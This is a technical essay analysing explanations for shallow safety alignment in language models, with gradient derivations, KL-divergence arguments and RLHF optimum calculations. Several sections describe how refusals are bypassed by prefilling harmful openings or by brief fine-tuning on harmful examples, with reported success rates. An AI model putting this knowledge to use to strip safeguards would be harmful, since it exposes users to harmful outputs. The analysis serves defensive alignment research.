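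The gradients above the diagonal also train late predictions, by making the processing of early tokens more useful later. To measure this effect, Wu and colleagues trained one 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model normally and another "myopically", cutting off the gradient from each loss to the hidden states of earlier positions. The myopic model's average loss was 3.40, only slightly higher than the normal model's 3.28. A model with no access to earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33.

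The myopic model was slightly better at the beginning of a text and worse further on. In ordinary training, gradients from late losses therefore seem to improve late predictions at a small cost to early ones. Wu and colleagues found that the effect grew with scale in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These experiments used general text and 64-token sequences, and they measured how useful the gradients were rather than how large. The result may not carry over to safety training in larger models, but it shows why a position's own gradient and the gradient flowing back from later losses should be measured separately.

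Sharing parameters also weakens the step from weak gradients to unfinished learning, because training at other positions can change late predictions too.

### Counting divergence as error

In the accumulated-error formula, $\epsilon_i$ is called "alignment deviation", but it is calculated as the divergence between the aligned model and the base model. Alignment training is supposed to produce that divergence. If training had no effect, $\epsilon_i$ would be zero at every position, and so would the error. A model that had learned to refuse in every harmful context would have a large error.

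Bach and colleagues' own results show how misleading this can be. They tested contrastive decoding, which penalizes the base model's preferred tokens during generation. It raised the divergence from about 1.8 to 10 at early positions and from about 0.5 to 6 at late ones. After a four-token harmful opening, the share of harmful outputs fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. They treat the higher divergence as a sign of better safety.

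With the same numbers, the error formula gives an $\text{Error}(19)$ of about 21 without the intervention and 146 with it, assuming that every influence equals 1 and that the divergence declines in a straight line over 19 positions. The intervention increases the error sevenfold while almost eliminating harmful outputs.

The formula also makes error grow with position when nothing is decaying. If every divergence and every influence were 1, $\text{Error}(t)$ would equal $t-1$, because later positions have more terms in their sum. A better measure would compare the aligned model with what it should have learned, as Lyu and colleagues do for early positions in their definition of shallow alignment.

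This formula is also in tension with the claim that late gradients are weak. Early errors can overwhelm later positions only if early hidden states strongly influence late predictions. Influence is the length of the gradient of the late prediction with respect to the early hidden state $h_i$. By the chain rule, this gradient multiplied by the sensitivity of $h_i$ to the parameters is one of the contributions to $\text{GradMag}(t)$. So if influence is strong, late loss terms should tend to have large parameter gradients, unless the contributions cancel or the hidden state barely responds to the parameters.

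Influence also depends on how predictable the late token is. When the model already gives that token a probability of 0.99, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to the logits has a length of at most 0.014. Influence will then be small unless the logits are extremely sensitive to $h_i$. A response could therefore have low influence scores because the model is very confident in its later tokens, even if the first words determined the whole direction of the response.

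### Evidence about gradients

Neither version of the paper reports a value of $\text{GradMag}$, $\text{Influence}$ or $\text{Error}$ for any model. The results are KL divergences, counts of tokens that the base model favors, attack success rates and benchmark scores. These describe the models' behavior after training, but the gradients that are supposed to explain that behavior remain hypothetical.

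Qi and colleagues had already measured the same gradient quantity in a different setting, where they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples to see how quickly it would lose its safety. The loss and the gradient norm were both much larger at the first few positions than at later ones. After six gradient steps, the share of harmful outputs had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the distributions over the first few tokens had changed the most.

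This confirms that gradients can concentrate on early positions, but it doesn't show that position is the reason. Qi and colleagues attribute the larger gradients to the higher loss. An aligned model assigns very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer, but much higher probability to the rest once the opening is given. The experiment also began with a model whose alignment was already shallow, so its gradients may be a result of shallow alignment and can't show what caused it. Testing the claim would require measuring the gradients throughout safety training, starting from the base model.

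The effect of fine-tuning on other data varies less regularly with position. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that when developers fine-tune a safe model on a custom dataset, the largest shifts toward less safe behavior occur in the first few tokens. Excluding the first five tokens of every response from training made the model safer than standard fine-tuning did. But some later tokens, such as the seventh, also shifted significantly. Such exceptions could occur if the training signal depended on the particular token, but not if it simply faded with position.

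Training experiments test more directly whether a model can learn at late positions. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary refusals and another on refusals that began at position 51, after 50 tokens of harmful text. When they then forced outputs to begin with 50 harmful tokens, 80.4% were harmful after ordinary refusal training and 9.0% after training on late refusals. Both versions used the SFT loss, so the signal at position 51 was evidently strong enough for the model to learn from when the training data contained a refusal there.

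If position alone determined gradient size, the gradient there would be weak, however unlikely the refusal was. The result is easier to explain with Lyu and colleagues' account of shallow alignment, in which gradient size depends mainly on how badly the model predicts the token. The experiment did not compare equally surprising tokens at positions 1 and 51, so it does not rule out some additional weakening with position.

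The declining profile is not inevitable either. The divergence in *ShallowDefend* peaked near the decision token, even though that model also generates one token at a time and its training used gradients of token log-probabilities.

Lyu and colleagues' competing explanation, published in June 2026, does not cite Bach and colleagues, and neither does *ShallowDefend*. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the gradient argument or direct reply to it.

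### Three meanings of decay

"Decay" can mean that the gradient for each token gets smaller with position, that the change in the next-token distribution gets smaller, or that learning stops short of its target. Bach and colleagues infer small changes from small gradients, and incomplete learning from small changes, but each can occur without the others.

Suppose half the refusals in a dataset continue with one word and half with another, and the model gives each word a probability of 0.5. Every example then produces a logit gradient of length 0.71, but the gradients from the two halves point in opposite directions and average to zero. The model doesn't change despite the large gradient for each token, and learning is complete because the predictions already match the data. If the model instead gives a late word a probability of 0.99 and the data always contain that word, the gradient is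 tiny and the distribution hardly changes, because there is almost nothing left to learn.

Behavior late in a response can also change when the gradient there is exactly zero. In one version of *ShallowDefend*, the developers trained only on the tokens up to the decision, not on the reply. This model was more robust than the fully trained one, though it also refused more harmless requests. Its replies changed because they followed different decisions. A KL profile measures how much the next-token distribution changes when the context is identical, and here it may not have changed.

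To show that gradients shrink with position, researchers would need to record $\text{GradMag}(t)$ throughout safety training, starting from the base model. They would also need to account for how predictable each token is, for example by dividing the parameter gradient by the length of the logit gradient, which measures the prediction error. The table below uses the logit gradients from the earlier two-token example, where the correct tokens had probabilities of 0.05 and 0.99. The parameter gradients are invented, with two possibilities for the late position.

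| Case | Logit gradient | Parameter gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1.34 | 13.4 | 10 |
| Position 50, no decay | 0.014 | 0.14 | 10 |
| Position 50, tenfold decay | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1 |

The parameter gradient is far smaller in both late cases than at position 1, but the network weakens the signal on its way to the parameters only in the last case. The ratio depends on both the direction and the size of the error, so researchers would have to average over many tokens. They could also place the same refusal after harmless introductions of different lengths and compare tokens with equal probabilities. For RLHF and DPO, the measurement would have to include the weights $w_t$ and use the responses each method trains on.

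A smaller change in distribution at late positions is easier to establish, and KL profiles already provide evidence of it for several open models. The two models being compared must come from the same line of training. In one analysis, Bach and colleagues compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from an earlier release, so some of the divergence may reflect differences between the releases. To test whether weak late gradients cause the small late changes, researchers could repeat the safety training without the late loss terms. An unchanged KL profile would mean that those terms had contributed little, while a drop in late divergence would mean that they had contributed more than the argument allows.

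Incomplete learning is the hardest to establish because learning can only be incomplete relative to a target. For the late words of a refusal, the target is the distribution of words in the training data. Researchers could measure the loss at each position on new refusals, then continue training on the original data. If the loss at late positions kept falling, the original training had stopped too early. Ordinary SFT data contain no target for what follows a harmful opening, so a model that continues harmfully may have learned everything it could from its data.

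RLHF does define a target for continuations of a harmful opening, because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the best solution to its objective applies to them too. Suppose the reference model turns to a refusal in 1% of these continuations, the reward is one point higher when it does, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Refusals then gain a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to the other continuations, so the ideal model would refuse more than 99% of the time. A trained model that continued harmfully would be far from this ideal, and in that sense its learning would be incomplete. But this could happen without the gradient weakening with position, if the model almost never opened harmfully during training, as the data-coverage hypothesis proposes.

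Testing Bach and colleagues' proposed fix can't show which of these causes is responsible, because the fix adds training on harmful responses and a new penalty. Any improvement could come from the new data or the new objective rather than from completing the original training.

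## Why the later words of a refusal teach little in supervised fine-tuning

A base model gives a low probability to the first words of a refusal but a much higher one to the words after them, because a text that begins with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal. Lyu and colleagues use this difference to explain shallow alignment. A token that the model already predicts well produces a small gradient, so supervised fine-tuning on a refusal should mainly raise the probability of its first words. Bach and colleagues attribute weak late gradients to position itself, whereas on Lyu and colleagues' account, a late token would teach as much as an early one if the model predicted both equally badly.

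### Autoregressive consistency

The property behind this account is autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue confidently in the direction its response has already taken. Formally, a base model has it on a dataset if, for every response and every error level $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ such that

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

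With $\epsilon = 0.01$, every token after $t_c$ must have a probability above 99%. Some texts come close to this, such as program code, where the syntax and the program's purpose often leave only one sensible next token. Lyu and colleagues assume that the same holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers in safety data.

Real responses have finite length, so any model satisfies the definition if $t_c$ is set at the last token. The argument holds only if $t_c$ is just a few tokens and $\epsilon$ is small, and only measurement can establish that.

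### From confident predictions to small gradients

Training changes the next-token probabilities by changing the logits, and the softmax function responds only weakly to its logits when one probability is close to 1. The softmax Jacobian describes this response. It is a matrix $A$ whose entries are the rates at which each probability changes as each logit rises:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_j)$$

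If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, every entry in the softmax Jacobian has size 0.25, so raising one token's logit by 0.1 shifts about 0.025 of probability to that token. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, every entry has size 0.0099, and the same rise shifts only about 0.001.

Lyu and colleagues turn this into a general limit. They measure the size of the matrix by its Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The eigenvalues of $A$ all lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares, which equals $\|A\|_F^2$, can't exceed their plain sum, which equals $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. If the correct token $y$ has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, then

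$$\|A\|_F^2 \;\le\; 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; 1 - p_y^2 \;<\; 2\epsilon$$

The next step goes from logits to parameters. Suppose the derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters never exceed a size $C$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probabilities is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. Supervised fine-tuning uses the gradient of the log-probability, which is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, so at every late position

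$$\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\| < \frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

The logit gradient derived at the beginning gives a similar limit more directly. Its length is at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, so the length of the parameter gradient is at most $C\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$. The table compares the two limits for $C = 1$.

| Probability of the correct token | Limit from the Jacobian | Limit from the logit gradient |
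|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.71 |

At a token probability of 0.99, the Jacobian limit on the logit gradient's length is ten times larger than it needs to be, so near-certain tokens produce even smaller gradients than the proof shows. Below a probability of about 0.62, the limit adds no constraint because it exceeds $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41), the maximum length of any logit gradient.

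Even if each late token has a small gradient, the late tokens together can outweigh the early ones because there are many more of them. One Llama-2-7B-Chat refusal quoted by Qi and colleagues is 325 tokens long. In a response with 5 early tokens, each with a probability of 0.05, and 300 late ones, the lengths of the early logit gradients add up to 6.7. For the upper limits on the late gradients' lengths to add up to less than that, each late token needs a probability above 99.975% by the Jacobian route, or above 98.4% by the shorter one.

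### From one update to many

So far the argument covers only the gradient at the start of training. Every position shares the same parameters, so updates from the first words of a refusal could still change the later predictions. The Jacobian limits this effect too, because a softmax that barely responds to changes in its logits barely responds to those caused by other tokens' updates. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the late probabilities have moved by less than about $\eta\, C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ times the norm of the loss gradient. They are therefore still close to 1, and the same argument applies to the next step with a slightly larger error.

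Lyu and colleagues' theorem repeats this over $K$ steps. Write $s_k$ for the length of step $k$ and $B$ for a limit on the second derivatives of the late probabilities. The error level then grows according to

$$\epsilon_{k+1} = \epsilon_k + C\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}\, s_k + \frac{B}{2}s_k^2$$

Its middle term is the linear change, and the last term accounts for curvature. If the total length of the training steps is small enough, the gradients at late tokens stay small throughout training, and the model's distributions at those tokens end within a chosen distance $\delta$ of the base model's. The proof also covers DPO, whose weight only rescales the same token gradients.

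The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The base model predicts every late token of the training responses with near certainty, meaning a probability above $1-\epsilon_0$ for a small $\epsilon_0$.
- The derivatives of the late logits stay below $C$, the second derivatives of the late probabilities stay below $B$, and the loss gradient stays below some constant $G$ during all of training.
- The total update is small. The product $\eta K G$, which is at least the combined length of all steps, must not exceed $(\sqrt{\epsilon_0+\delta}-\sqrt{\epsilon_0})/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the larger of $C/\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{B/2}$.
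- Training uses plain gradient descent. Lyu and colleagues' own experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the update of each parameter according to its recent gradients.

The condition on the total update is restrictive. With $\epsilon_0 = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $C = 1$, the combined length of the steps can be at most 0.205. If the same $C$ also holds at the first position, the logits there can move by at most 0.205. Softmax at least halves the length of any change, so no probability at that position can move by more than about 0.10. Safety training changes the probabilities at the start of a response far more than that, since it turns a model that usually answers harmful requests into one that almost always opens with a refusal.

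Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds at the early positions. The theorem could hold in such a run only if the early logits were much more sensitive to the parameters than the late ones, and nothing in the proof implies that they are. Late predictions may still stay near the base model in longer runs, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

Experiments also show directly that a model's confident predictions change when it trains on other tokens. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles. When they updated it only on tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more than when they updated it on those high-probability tokens themselves. In an ordinary training step, slightly fewer than half of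 the confident tokens that the reward favored became more likely. These results come from reinforcement learning, not fine-tuning on refusals, but they suggest that a probability of 0.75 or more does little to protect a token from other tokens' updates.

### The measured probabilities

In Lyu and colleagues' measurement, the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the next token at late positions an average probability of roughly 0.5, for both refusals and harmful answers. With an error of 0.5, the limit from the Jacobian is 2 per late token, which is longer than any logit gradient can be. The theorem therefore does not imply any concentration on early tokens at the measured probabilities.

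An average probability of 0.5 could mean that every late token has a probability of 0.5, or that half have 0.99 and half have 0.01. The loss would be 0.69 per token in the first case and 2.31 in the second. Which case holds makes no difference to the gradient, because $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$ is linear in $p$ and averages 0.71 in both.

These late gradients can't all be negligible unless the network shrinks them on the way to the parameters. In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that the parameter gradient of a token with probability $p$ has a length of at least $\gamma(1-p)$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest factor by which the network can scale a logit gradient and is assumed to be above zero. Yang and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds, both proportional to $1-p$, for the gradients inside the network. They also measured the gradient over all parameters and found its length roughly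 proportional to $1-p$. By that rule, a late token with a probability of 0.5 has a gradient about half as long as an early token with a probability of 0.05.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the gap but reply that 0.5 is already high for a single token in ordinary language, because many different continuations mean the same thing. They present their measurement as support for a softer version of autoregressive consistency, not for the exact assumption. The figure also depends on how the text was generated. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced the refusals by random sampling, and a base model can give a particular wording low probability while still being likely to continue the refusal. When Lin and colleagues always took the aligned model's most probable token, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave those tokens probabilities close to 1 near the end of responses.

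The softer version can explain weak late learning only if it concerns the decision to refuse, not the choice of each token. Let $P_t$ be the total probability of all next tokens that would continue the refusal. Summing the logit gradient $p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]$ over those tokens gives $P_t - 1$, so the push toward refusing in general has size $1-P_t$. This can be tiny even when the push toward one particular word is large.

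Qi and colleagues' prefilling results allow a rough estimate of this push. When the response was prefilled with "I cannot", the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful outputs 16.4% of the time. If those were the responses that left the refusal, the product of all later $P_t$ was about 0.836, so the values of $1-P_t$ over the rest of the response add up to about 0.18. With "I apologize, but I cannot", only 2.1% of the outputs were harmful, and the sum is about 0.02. By comparison, if all refusing words at the first position had a combined probability of 0.05, the push at that position alone would be 0.95. The two sums are probably too low, since Qi and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens and counted only the most harmful outputs.

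If these estimates are roughly right, the later words of a refusal may teach the model a fair amount about wording but very little about whether to refuse. Safety would then change little in the late part of the refusal because the base model was already refusing there, and longer training on the same data would add little.

*ProFit* offers some support for distinguishing wording from substance. It used Gemini 3 Pro to label tokens in reference answers as core to the reasoning or interchangeable, then computed each token's probability under a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Core tokens mostly had high probabilities, and most low-probability tokens were interchangeable. Leaving the low-probability tokens out of training raised the model's average benchmark score from 41.4 with ordinary fine-tuning to 52.3. The opening of a refusal would be an exception, because it is unlikely under the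 base model but determines whether the response is a refusal. Applying the same filter to safety data could therefore remove the tokens that teach a model to refuse.

### How late gradients add up

The relative weight of early and late tokens also depends on the directions of their gradients. At the measured average probability, 300 late logit gradients of length 0.71 have a combined length of 212 if they all point the same way, compared with 6.7 for the five early ones. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, their combined length grows only with the square root of their number. The table shows three idealized cases, again assuming that backpropagation to the parameters scales all logit gradients equally.

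| Directions of the gradients | 5 early tokens | 300 late tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 6.7 | 212 |
| All unrelated | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| Early the same, late unrelated, averaged over 16 refusals | 6.7 | 3.1 |

Early tokens dominate only in the last case, which is fairly plausible for safety data. Refusals start with a handful of phrases, so their early gradients should be similar across examples, while the later words vary with the request. Lyu and colleagues used 16 refusals in each training batch. But even a small component shared by the late gradients would reverse the result. If each late gradient had 5% of its length in a shared direction, those components alone would add up to 10.6, and averaging over more refusals would not reduce that total.

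*LESS* (2024), which describes a method for selecting training data, models each token's gradient as the sum of random noise and a part common to the whole sequence, determined for instance by its topic. In a longer text, the noise averages out and the common part remains. The paper treats this as a simplification, since neighboring tokens are related and their noise isn't independent. It also reports that shorter sequences have larger gradient norms.

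Cancellation is substantial in practice. In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) continued training the language model Pythia-410M in three ways: on ordinary text, with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO. In all three cases, for the matrices that decide which earlier tokens the model attends to, the length of the summed token gradients was only 0.06 to 0.09 times the sum of their individual lengths, so more than 90% canceled out. This ratio can't simply be applied to the 300 late tokens of a refusal, because it falls as the number of tokens grows even when the gradients point in random directions. A test of Lyu and colleagues' account would have to add up the early and late gradients separately over a batch of refusals. If the early ones dominated, it might be because the late ones cancel, not because they are individually small, as the theorem assumes.

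### Loss and gradient by position

The most direct measurements of gradients by position come from an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the alignment of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The loss and the gradient were both much larger at the first few positions than at later ones. After two gradient steps on batches of 64 examples, 22.4% of outputs were harmful, and after four steps, 76.4% were.

The gradient also peaked near the start of the answer when the training data were harmless. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on SQL Create Context, where it turns questions into database queries, and on Samsum, where it summarizes conversations. According to them, the peak arose because alignment training had made the model very confident that a reply to an ordinary request would begin with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in these datasets start immediately. After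 only 10 steps, the share of harmful outputs had risen to 13.6% for the database task and 22.1% for the summaries. After more than 600 steps, it was only slightly higher, at 14.9% and 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suspect that the large early updates also damage the model's refusal openings, which occupy the same positions.

In these experiments the early tokens were also the unlikely ones, so the curves alone can't separate the effect of position from the effect of low probability. But if the same model were trained on its own refusals, the gradient at those positions would be small, because the model already gives the opening tokens a very high probability. The context length and number of layers would be unchanged. The gradient therefore depends mainly on how unlikely the target token is, although position could still have some additional effect.

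Measurements in reinforcement learning agree with this. *GMTS* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which tokens to train on in reasoning tasks, reports that the gradient of a token's log-probability grows with the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary. The relationship is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. In that setting the model produces the tokens itself, so high entropy usually means an unlikely token. In fine-tuning, a token can be unlikely even when entropy is low. Before harmful fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat is almost certain to refuse, so its entropy at the start of a response is low, yet a harmful first word produces a very large gradient.

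Unlikely tokens can also appear far into a response. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) finds that in supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions, most tokens have a low loss, including those in simple calculations such as "3 + 2 = 5". A small number have a high loss, and many of these mark a turn in the reasoning. After training, the key reasoning tokens still had an average loss of 1.53 in solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and 1.78 in those by gpt-oss-120b, or typical probabilities of about 0.22 and 0.17. Refusals have few such turns after their opening, which may be why their loss is concentrated at the start.

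*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) also reports gradients by position, but it measures the gradient that reaches each position's hidden state from all the losses together, not the gradient of that position's own loss. The first token of the whole text received a gradient typically 10 to 100 times the average for the early tokens. In the parts of the network that pass information on to later positions, the gradient dropped sharply after the first token and then stayed fairly flat over most of the sequence. In a chat model, the first token belongs to the prompt or its formatting, so this peak falls outside the response. The flat stretch after it does not support a steady decline with position.

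Qi and colleagues' measurements all start from an aligned model. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a profile of gradient length by response position for a base model learning to refuse. Lyu and colleagues' probabilities suggest what such a profile might look like. If the first refusal tokens had a probability near 0.05 and the late ones near 0.5, the gradient per token would fall by about half and then level off well above zero.

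### Contexts that refusals do not contain

For supervised fine-tuning, the theorem covers responses that have begun as refusals. Ordinary safety data leave out responses with harmful openings, so even a model that had learned every late word of every refusal perfectly would have had no practice at starting a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer. The small gradients on late refusal words therefore can't by themselves explain why aligned models continue harmful openings.

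Lyu and colleagues attribute these failures to the same tendency, arguing that the base model also tends to continue a harmful answer once it has begun and that alignment training does not change this. The limit on changes from other tokens' updates could support this claim, since it applies wherever the model is nearly certain of the next token, even in contexts absent from the training data. But the measured probabilities for harmful answers were also only about 0.5, so refusal training could in principle change how the model continues a harmful opening through the shared parameters. Only tests of the model's behavior can show how much it does.

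Recovery data would produce a much stronger signal in these contexts. Suppose the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.001 after 49 tokens of a harmful answer. The logit gradient at position 50 would have a length of at least 0.999, compared with at most 0.71 for a late refusal word with a probability of 0.5.

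## Why reward training acts where harm is decided

In supervised fine-tuning, every word of a refusal is a target, and the model learns little from words it already predicts. In RLHF, the model has no target words. It writes a response and receives one score for all of it, so training affects the choice of a token only to the extent that a different token would have changed the expected score. Young (2026) proves in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that RLHF therefore trains the model at the positions where a response becomes harmful or harmless, and not after them. Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual objective, so better optimization or more data would not make it deeper. The theorem is sound, but the conclusion is too strong, because a response can open harmfully and still turn out safe.

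### How expected harm changes during a response

Young assumes a harm score between 0 and 1 for every complete response. Training minimizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\text{Harm}(y)] + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on harm. This is the RLHF objective with the reward equal to minus the harm score, the base model as the reference, and $\lambda = 1/\beta$. A $\beta$ of 0.1 corresponds to a harm weight of 10.

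The central quantity is the expected harm given the response so far:

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y) \mid x, y_{\le t}]$$

The average is over all the ways the current model might continue. Before the first token, $h_0$ is the model's expected harm on the prompt. After the last token, $h_T$ is the actual score. Each new token moves the estimate up or down, but the average of $h_t$ over the possible next tokens always equals $h_{t-1}$, which makes the sequence a martingale. A bookmaker's fair odds during a match behave the same way, because any predictable move would already be included in the odds.

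Write $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ for the change at position $t$. Harm information is the average squared change, $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$. Each change averages zero whatever came before it, so changes at different positions are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(\text{Harm}) = I_1 + I_2 + \cdots + I_T$$

Harm information $I_t$ thus measures how much of the final score's variance is resolved at position $t$. If $I_t$ is zero at every position after $k$, the first $k$ tokens determine the score. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon.

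### The gradient at each position

The score function, $s_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make token $y_t$ more likely. (The name comes from statistics and has nothing to do with the harm score.) A standard identity from reinforcement learning expresses the gradient of expected harm through it:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Harm}(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\Big]$$

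Now take one position. The tokens up to $t$ fix the value of $s_t$, and given those tokens the average harm is $h_t$. The contribution of position $t$ is therefore $\mathbb{E}[h_t s_t]$. The next-token probabilities always sum to 1, so raising some means lowering others, and $s_t$ averages zero over the possible next tokens. When one of two quantities averages zero, the average of their product is their covariance. This gives Young's formula for the gradient contribution of position $t$:

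$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[\text{Cov}(h_t,\, s_t \mid y_{<t})\big]$$

If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, $h_t$ doesn't vary and the covariance is zero. Beyond the harm horizon this is true in every context, so those positions contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm.

The formula does not depend on the position number $t$ itself. If a response became harmful or harmless only at position 80, the gradient would be concentrated there, which fits the divergence that peaked near the decision in *ShallowDefend*. Under Bach and colleagues' account, the signal at position 80 would be weak regardless of where harm was decided.

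An exact harm horizon is probably rare. Softmax gives every token some probability, so the condition can hold only if the harm score ignores everything after position $k$. A judge who reads the complete response would score "Sure" followed by a refusal as harmless. For real responses, a second result of Young's is more useful:

$$\|G_t\|^2 \le I_t\,\bar{F}$$

Here $\bar{F}$ is an upper limit on the average squared length of $s_t$ in any context. Positions with little harm information can have only small gradients, even if later tokens have some effect on the outcome.

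### A two-step example

Suppose the first token of a response begins either a refusal or a compliant answer, each with probability 0.5. A refusal is always harmless. In a compliant answer, the second token determines whether the response is harmful, and the probability of harm is 90%.

Expected harm starts at 0.45. The first token moves it to 0 or 0.9, a change of 0.45 in each case, so the harm information at the first token is $0.45^2 = 0.2025$. The second token matters only after compliance, where the outcome has a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Half of all responses comply, so the harm information at the second token is $0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.045$. The two add up to 0.2475, the variance of an outcome with a probability of 0.45.

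Suppose training raises the probability of refusal to 0.99 and leaves the second step unchanged. The gradients in the table are the derivatives of expected harm with respect to the log-odds of complying (first token) and of continuing harmfully (second token).

| | Refusal at 0.50 | Refusal at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.45 | 0.009 |
| Harm information, first token | 0.2025 | 0.0080 |
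| Harm information, second token | 0.045 | 0.0009 |
| Gradient, first token | 0.225 | 0.0089 |
| Gradient, second token | 0.045 | 0.0009 |

The signal shrinks everywhere as training succeeds, about 25-fold at the first token and 50-fold at the second. This doesn't matter at the first token, where little is left to gain by refusing more often, but it is a problem at the second, because 90% of the responses that comply are still harmful, as before. The variance after compliance is still 0.09, but only 1% of responses now reach that point, so the signal at the second token is $0.01 \times 0.09 = 0.0009$.

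Low harm information at a position can therefore mean that what the model writes no longer affects the outcome, or that it still does in situations the model rarely reaches. Young's limit on the gradient is also loose for rare situations. In the right-hand column, the limit at the second token is 0.009, ten times the actual gradient.

### Harm information and KL divergence

To explain KL profiles, Young has to connect the gradient during training with the divergence at the end of it. For a small harm weight, the best model stays close to the base model, and the divergence at position $t$ is approximately

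$$D_t \approx \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,G_t^{\top}\bar{F}_t^{-1}G_t \;\le\; \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,I_t$$

where $\bar{F}_t$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution at position $t$ responds to the parameters. The two sides are equal if training can adjust the next-token distribution freely in every context. In the two-step example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the divergence would be about 0.0010 at the first token and 0.0002 at the second. The KL profile would have the same shape as the profile of harm information.

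The formula doesn't fit the published measurements well, though. A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the predicted divergence can't exceed $\lambda^2/8$. To match the 1.8 that Bach and colleagues found at early positions, the harm weight $\lambda$ would have to be at least 3.8, and at that size the terms the approximation omits are no longer small.

The contexts also differ. $D_t$ is an average over responses written by the aligned model, which mostly refuses harmful prompts, whereas Qi and colleagues computed their profile on harmful answers. $D_t$ could therefore be close to zero at a position where the divergence along a harmful answer is large.

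### What the best possible model would do

The RLHF objective has a known optimal solution, so we can check, for any harm weight $\lambda$, whether shallow alignment is optimal. When the reward is based on a harm score, the solution multiplies the base model's probability of each response $y$ by $e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}(y)}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

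This solution assigns probabilities to complete responses, whereas a KL profile needs next-token probabilities. To get them, add up the probabilities of all complete responses that share the beginning $y_{\le t}$. The sum is the base probability of that beginning times the average of $e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}}$ over the base model's continuations, up to the rescaling constant. Doing the same for $y_{<t}$ and dividing removes the constant:

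$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}} \mid x, y_{\le t}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}} \mid x, y_{<t}\big]}$$

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives next-token probabilities from such ratios of beginnings. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) gives the form that uses expected future values.

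If nothing the model writes can change the harm score any more, the numerator equals the denominator for every token and the optimum is the base model. In that case Young is right. But suppose a response has opened harmfully and the base model would still turn it into a safe one 10% of the time. With a harm weight of 5, safe continuations keep a weight of 1 and harmful ones get $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067. The best model then ends safely with probability

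$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.0067} \approx 0.94$$

In general the optimum adds $\lambda$ to the log-odds of a safe ending. The table gives the share of safe endings for other cases.

| Base model ends safely | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 5$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 94% | above 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% | 96% |

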